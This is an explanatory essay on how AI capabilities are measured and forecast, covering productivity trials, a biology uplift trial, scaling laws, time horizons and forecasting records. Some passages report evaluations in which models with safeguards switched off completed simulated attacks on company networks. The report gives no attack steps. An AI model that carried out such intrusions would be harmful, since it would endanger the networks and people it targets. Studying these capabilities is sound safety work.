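A trial of people using AI at work takes far longer to repeat than an automated test, and its result depends on much more than the model. If a programmer with an AI assistant finishes a job late, the model may have written bad code, the editing software may have been hard to use, or a colleague may have taken a week to review the work. A better model would fix the bad code but not the slow review, so some findings from real work should go out of date faster than others.

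### Experienced developers in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR. It involved 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

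Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a reported bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time. The developers completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result.

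| Source | Change in time per job when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% shorter |
| The developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The margin of error on the increase in time runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is much better evidence that AI slowed these developers down than of how much it slowed them.

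Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The AI was also unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

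The paper includes a list of conclusions that the trial does not support:

- that AI fails to speed up many or most software developers;
- that it fails to speed up people in other kinds of work;
- that AI systems of the near future won't speed up developers in this same setting;
- that nobody could use the existing systems more effectively;
- that developers with much more experience of AI wouldn't gain from it;
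- that these 16 developers gain from it on no tasks at all.

Some readers respected these limits and others didn't. Marcus kept the word "may" in his headline, *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*. But a reader commenting on a participant's post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, drew the first conclusion on the list of those the trial doesn't support, writing that, apart from the least competent programmers on the most routine tasks, "AI is more likely to slow developers down than speed them up".

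An earlier trial also counts against the comment. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same realistic task. Those using Google's internal AI tools from the summer of 2024 finished about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. Models generally improved between this trial and METR's, so weak models can't easily explain the slowdown METR found. A more likely reason is that METR's developers were working on code they knew very well, where an assistant can help less.

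### METR's attempt to repeat the trial

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on a more varied set of projects. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both margins of error include zero, and METR calls the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

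A growing share of developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part.

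The experiment can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it would speed up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each without AI, and AI cuts nine of them by 5% and the tenth to one hour. AI saves 13.5% of the time across all ten, but if the developer holds back the tenth, the measured saving is only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports this. AI saved about 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a large saving, the kind they tended to hold back.

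People soon overstated this result too. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrects posts announcing that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. The figure applied to ten people, and METR had said not to rely on it.

Other evidence from 2026 points to larger gains, but each source has a weakness. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Such reports can be mistaken, since the developers in the first trial felt faster with AI when they were slower. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, a coding agent, and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, three AI models made those time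 estimates, and people who build a coding agent are probably unusually good at using one.

Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming each line is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption is doubtful because when developers in the 2025 trial could use AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the job and still took longer. But adjusting for that much extra code would still leave an increase of a little over fivefold. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to coding in late 2026, even though nobody has measured the present gain well.

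### Novices in a biology laboratory

Field trials can also test whether AI helps people do dangerous things. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

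The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without.

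AI may have helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

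The title includes the date of the systems, so no reader should mistake the result for one about the models of late 2026. The paper came out six months after the trial ended, which is quick for a randomised trial, but newer models were already available by then. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems specialised for biology and warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

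Some of the problems came from the models, which often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task. A more accurate model would remove that obstacle even if users asked the same questions. Other obstacles had more to do with the users and the work. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models could not see what those participants were doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a hand technique is easier to learn by watching it.

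Novices gained far more when they worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A late-2026 model might therefore help more with the choosing and calculating in laboratory work than with the parts that need manual skill. This is a guess, and the 2025 trial can neither confirm it nor rule out a much larger effect, so a company needs newer evidence to judge whether its newest model crosses a biology threshold.

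### Why agents disappointed in 2025

At the start of 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. His colleague Kevin Weil gave paperwork and hotel bookings as examples. A year later, computer scientist Cal Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* concluded that none of this had happened outside programming. In one case, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. Gary Marcus told Newport that the language models behind such agents would never be able to deliver what the companies had promised.

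Weak models are one possible cause. If so, agents should improve as models do, and in programming they have. The best score on one series of independent agent tests nearly doubled between October 2024 and July 2026. But weak models can't be the whole explanation. Newport notes that coding agents were already impressive when the general ones failed, and companies built both on the same kinds of model. Programming suits agents unusually well because the work is all text and an agent can run the code to see whether it works. On a property website, by contrast, the agent works from a picture of a page designed for people.

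That points to immature products, in which case better software should help even when the model stays the same. Software of this kind raised GPT-5's scores considerably on the Project Euler problems, though those are mathematics rather than office work. One reader who had agreed with Newport commented under the article that OpenClaw, an agent program released in November 2025, had changed their mind, because its makers seemed to have cleverly combined existing AI with ordinary software, but this is one person's impression. The failure with the drop-down menu could have come from either the model or the software that clicked for it, and nobody can tell which without trying another model with the same software.

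Slow adoption can't explain the menu, since somebody was using the agent at the time, but it may explain why companies' output changed so little. Dubach cites data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring software teams. In June 2025, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes than others, but reviewing took 91% longer and the organisation's overall performance stayed flat. If writing code takes 40% of the time on a project, writing it twice as fast shortens the project by only 20%, and by less if the extra code has to wait for a reviewer. Heavy users may differ from other teams in other ways, so AI may not have caused all of this.

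Adoption in programming soon sped up. By February 2026 METR was finding it harder to recruit developers, because a growing share of them did not want to do half their work without AI. The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic also suggests that agents have materially changed what at least one company produces, which counts against Marcus's "never", though it is little evidence of how well agents handle hotel bookings. Newport's report on 2025 was fair, but his broader claim that "we actually don't know how to build the digital employees" was already becoming doubtful for software when he wrote it.

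### Google DeepMind on its own pace

AI companies also report on their own use of AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved.

According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (Faridi, 2026) traces the remarks to the Financial Times.

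The two statements can both be true. Suppose a project needs four weeks of debugging and ten weeks of training runs and human decisions. If AI cuts the debugging to one week, the project takes eleven weeks instead of fourteen. Someone working on the project could reasonably call AI a major factor, while a safety assessor looking for a dramatic change could reasonably call the 21% saving insignificant. The statements also served different purposes. A finding of no acceleration makes a new model look safer to release, and an executive in a newspaper interview has reason to present the laboratory as moving fast.

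Faster releases are weak evidence of AI's contribution because other things also affect release speed. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported in July that, according to current and former employees, poor morale was contributing to delays at Google DeepMind. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was reportedly months late. A laboratory that recovers from such a slump will speed up even if AI does no more of the work than before. Both statements concern one organisation in 2026, and neither supports a general claim that AI does or doesn't accelerate AI research.

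### What a better model would change

| Finding | Depends mainly on | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers rejected most of the AI's suggestions | Model | More accurate code |
| Models gave novices the wrong DNA sequences | Model | Better sequence analysis |
| AI helped less on code the developers knew well | Both | A model that learns a project as thoroughly as its maintainers |
| Novices didn't show the model what they were doing | Setting | Training, or a camera that is always on |
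| Finished code waited for review | Setting | More reviewers, or rules that let AI approve changes |
| Developers felt faster when they were slower | Setting | Measurement, or a speed-up too large to mistake for a slowdown |

The entries under "setting" can change as models become more capable. For example, a company may let AI approve code once it trusts the model enough. METR saw its setting change when its developers changed which tasks they took on and began to run several agents at once.

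Researchers could separate the effect of changes in the models from that of changes in people's skill at using them by running the biology trial again with three groups: one without AI, one with the mid-2025 models and one with current models. Any difference between the two AI groups would come from the models. If the old models gave people a larger advantage over the group without AI than they did in 2025, then people had become better at using them. The trial would need far more than 153 participants if success remained as rare, and the companies would have to keep the old models running.

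## Trends across generations of models

Researchers can easily run dozens of old and new models through the same automated test, though such comparisons are expensive in a biology laboratory. Suppose a model solves 5% of the tasks. If its three predecessors also solved about 5%, something seems to be limiting all four. If they solved 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, scores are rising quickly and the 5% will probably be out of date soon. Researchers who test only one model can't tell these cases apart. The planning results showed a similarly steep rise from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

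Comparing generations of models requires fixed tasks, fixed scoring and similar configurations. Even then, the comparison describes only past models. A trend is a better guide to future models when researchers know what caused it, and they know most about how scale affects pretraining.

### Scaling laws

During pretraining, researchers measure a model's prediction errors with the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 7 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

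In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters (adjustable connection strengths), data and computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to over 400 models:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For their own model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both N and D ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.81 and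 the perplexity from about 7 to about 6.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was accurate, but OpenAI could not tell from it which tasks GPT-4 would be able to do.

Because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, a model can learn to multiply without a noticeable change in the loss curve. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to nearly 1. The loss on those tokens falls from 6.9 to almost zero, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00007.

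Pretraining loss also does not reflect post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

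### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance at a task and larger ones did much better. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on some arithmetic tasks until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

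If many abilities appear suddenly as models grow, a long record of failure is weak evidence about what the next model can do. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) disputed the evidence for these jumps, arguing that they often come from the scoring rule. Under exact-match scoring, an answer with four of five digits right gets zero, the same as nonsense. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved gradually with model size. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above zero on exact match.

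"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

LeCun's formula assumes that a model makes errors independently and never corrects them. Under those assumptions, the model's chance of getting every step of a ten-step task right is its per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

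| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, of 10 | All 10 steps right | All 50 steps right, in a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 8% |

The average number of correct steps rises by less than a fifth, while the share of ten-step tasks finished rises more than fivefold. Improvement on the 50-step task looks even more abrupt. A tester who gave each of four such models 20 attempts at it would probably record no successes for the first three and one or two for the last, and so would miss most of the progress.

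The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. Someone who tracked only finished attacks would have seen the success rate rise from zero to 30% with no warning.

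The steps were probably not equally hard. If they had been, and each run had ended at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would have finished about two runs in ten. One difficult step near the end can keep the full score at zero even when a model improves at everything else, and a partial score does not guarantee that the next model will get past that step.

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't show that every jump comes from the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring that gives partial credit. The abrupt score may also be the one that matters, since a bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits right is useless to the customer. But a forecaster who sees repeated scores of zero should check whether a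 finer score has been improving.

### When larger models did worse

On some tasks, larger models do worse. Ian McKenzie and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find such tasks and describe eleven winners in *Inverse Scaling*. In one, the model judges whether a bet was a good decision. For example, a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $60, and he wins. The decision was still bad, because the bet loses $39 on average. In the examples given in the prompt, good decisions had always turned out well and bad ones badly. Larger models were more likely to pick up this misleading pattern and judge the decision by its outcome.

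Wei and colleagues then tried the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022, before McKenzie's paper), they report that performance kept falling as models grew on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. Their explanation is that each task contains an easier, misleading task. Small models can do neither, medium-sized ones learn the misleading one, and the largest learn to ignore it. GPT-4 later answered nearly all the betting questions correctly.

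Extending the downward trends would have given the wrong prediction for six tasks. Scale did not fix the other four, at least up to the size of PaLM, so it would also have been wrong to assume that scale fixes everything.

### Two hard tests

Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-written questions from across academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

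The two scores exaggerate the change somewhat. The organisers kept only questions that frontier models of the time got wrong, and those models had no tools. A model that can search the web may also find a published question with its answer. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, so a perfect score may not be desirable. Still, selecting questions this way can make the first score too low, but it can't explain how a later model gets three-quarters of them right.

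The change was faster in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, which has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

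GPT-5.6 Sol had come out only in July. But success in every run is another all-or-nothing score, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or other prompts. Time and cost changed less abruptly between the two models that succeeded. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

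In this test, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than intended. A company with an alert security team would be harder to attack. But AISI regards the result as a minimum for what these models can do. The claim that AI can't break into a hardened network without help is now false for this network, and supporting the same claim about defended networks would require a separate test.

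### Time horizons

A test that all models fail or all models pass can't show a trend. METR avoids this problem by using tasks that range from very short to very long. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's 50% time horizon. The Project Euler study also used this measure; METR's version is based on how long human experts take to do the tasks.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task and times people doing the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, plotting the probability of success against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a 50% probability of success.

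From 2019 to January 2026, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5, so the trend implied a longest horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, allowed for a recent speed-up and guessed 24. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged this forecast much too conservative.

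The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range the new model barely beats the old one, and at the top it is about 13 times ahead. The range is this wide because the test is saturated. Opus 4.6 could do nearly all the tasks, so few long ones were left to show where it failed. Saturation also makes the estimates more sensitive to small choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, horizons for recent models fell by up to 20% and those for older ones by less.

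METR's estimate of how fast models' time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

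Doubling the length of the tasks AI can complete takes more improvement at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a study of 228 tasks and 26 models, found that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth up to 30 minutes was a poor reason to expect rapid growth afterwards, but models have since gone well beyond that length.

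METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". AISI has repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress on cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend.

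### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI and that developers should use it as a shared measure for safety standards.

METR analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

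The exact multiple is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's later comments, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. It adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and that it used only a small sample of code.

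Whether the fast decline continues depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research at once. A catch-up ends when the backlog is used up. If AI is instead speeding up the research behind each new model, the decline could continue or steepen. Less than a year of data from one company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

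The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Reasoning models made large gains in mathematics, coding and planning over the same period, so the flat loss did not mean that progress had stopped. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, two broad capability indices showed no matching acceleration, according to Techkoll. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and using it well can raise test scores even when the loss doesn't change.

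### What a trend line leaves out

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four capability measures, tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the Epoch Capabilities Index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. If both jumps came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, they are one-off gains, and forecasters shouldn't expect the rate to double again without another new method. Growth could also flatten as computing power becomes harder to add.

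Most of these measures use tasks that a program can check, which are also the tasks that suit reinforcement learning. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An index that averages many tests can rise steadily while abilities like these barely improve. One round of results can't show whether they are improving, but repeating the same tasks with the next generation of models would allow a comparison.

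Even for programming, a passing score can overstate how useful the work is. METR's *Notes* describes a study in which recent agents' code for SWE-bench Verified passed all the automatic tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real projects are messier than test tasks, so the two kinds of figure don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is still too large for a 12-hour horizon to mean that a model can do any 12-hour job.

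A trend can be used to predict roughly when models will reach a given level on the task it measures. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Reaching 48 hours requires two doublings, which take eight months if horizons double every four months and fourteen if they double every seven. A forecaster could therefore have expected METR to measure a 48-hour horizon between October 2026 and April 2027, with some chance of an earlier or later date because the starting figure was so rough. The same trend can't be used to predict when a model will design useful evaluations, because METR hasn't measured that ability over several generations. It also can't show that any task is impossible, since a score that has stayed at zero may rise once models can do one more difficult step.

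## Forecast records, and how to forecast a limit

Since the 1950s, people have predicted what AI would and wouldn't do by particular dates, and many of those dates have passed. The results show which way forecasters have tended to err and how often people disagree, once the date arrives, about what a forecast meant.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 a tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and the progress of related technologies. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chance each group had assigned to what happened.

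| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, but AI did better than both groups expected on all four questions. A general underestimate of language models would produce all four errors, so they aren't independent.

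The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So they were not simply cautious about technology in general.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. Predicting no change would have worked badly for AI scores.

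The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. A survey in late 2025 covered the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

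A reader commented that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems. With so few problems, a model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run would get at least five right by luck about one time in six. The forecast was still much too low, but "five years early" makes the error sound more exact than it was.

In spring 2026 LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

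Forecasts for a single year have done better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Some respondents justified their Cybench forecasts by citing the benchmark's difficulty rather than extending the existing trend, which Epoch AI suggests partly explains the error.

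### When AI would match the forecasters

Forecasters have also had to predict when AI would forecast as well as they do. ForecastBench compares the two on questions about future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

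In October 2025 the superforecasters' score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, was 0.081, where lower is better. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. Assuming a linear trend, they projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. They compared this with informal predictions by the statistician Nate Silver, who said 10–15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who said 1–2 years.

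LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median answers were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the question. It also reports that many respondents who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little, partly because the benchmark compares current AI with forecasts that people made in 2024 on different questions.

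The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. That is four months before the date on the trend line and well within its range. It doesn't settle the LEAP question, because "indistinguishable" is weaker than "better". The leading entry, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its success refutes the claim that AI systems can't match superforecasters, but not the claim that a language model can't match them without help.

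Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human side of this comparison dates from 2024. But a contest with people who were still forecasting gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

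In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) revisits his claim from a year earlier that the best language models "still can't compete" with top human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, thinks this was probably true then but no longer believes it. The word "still" and the restriction to certain questions made the claim easy to check and withdraw. New claims should be worded as carefully. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI equals or beats top humans at "traditional forecasting questions", but treats as open how well it does on other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

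### Two bets

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet money on an AI forecast. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had just come out and was bad at compositionality, which here means putting the parts of a picture together as the prompt describes. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander recalls guessing that a few months of research would fix such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

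They bet $100 on five prompts, including the astronaut and a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025 the best image model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, Gwern Branwen would judge.

Allowing ten attempts made the test easier than it sounds. A model that draws a prompt correctly only 7% of the time has about an even chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten.

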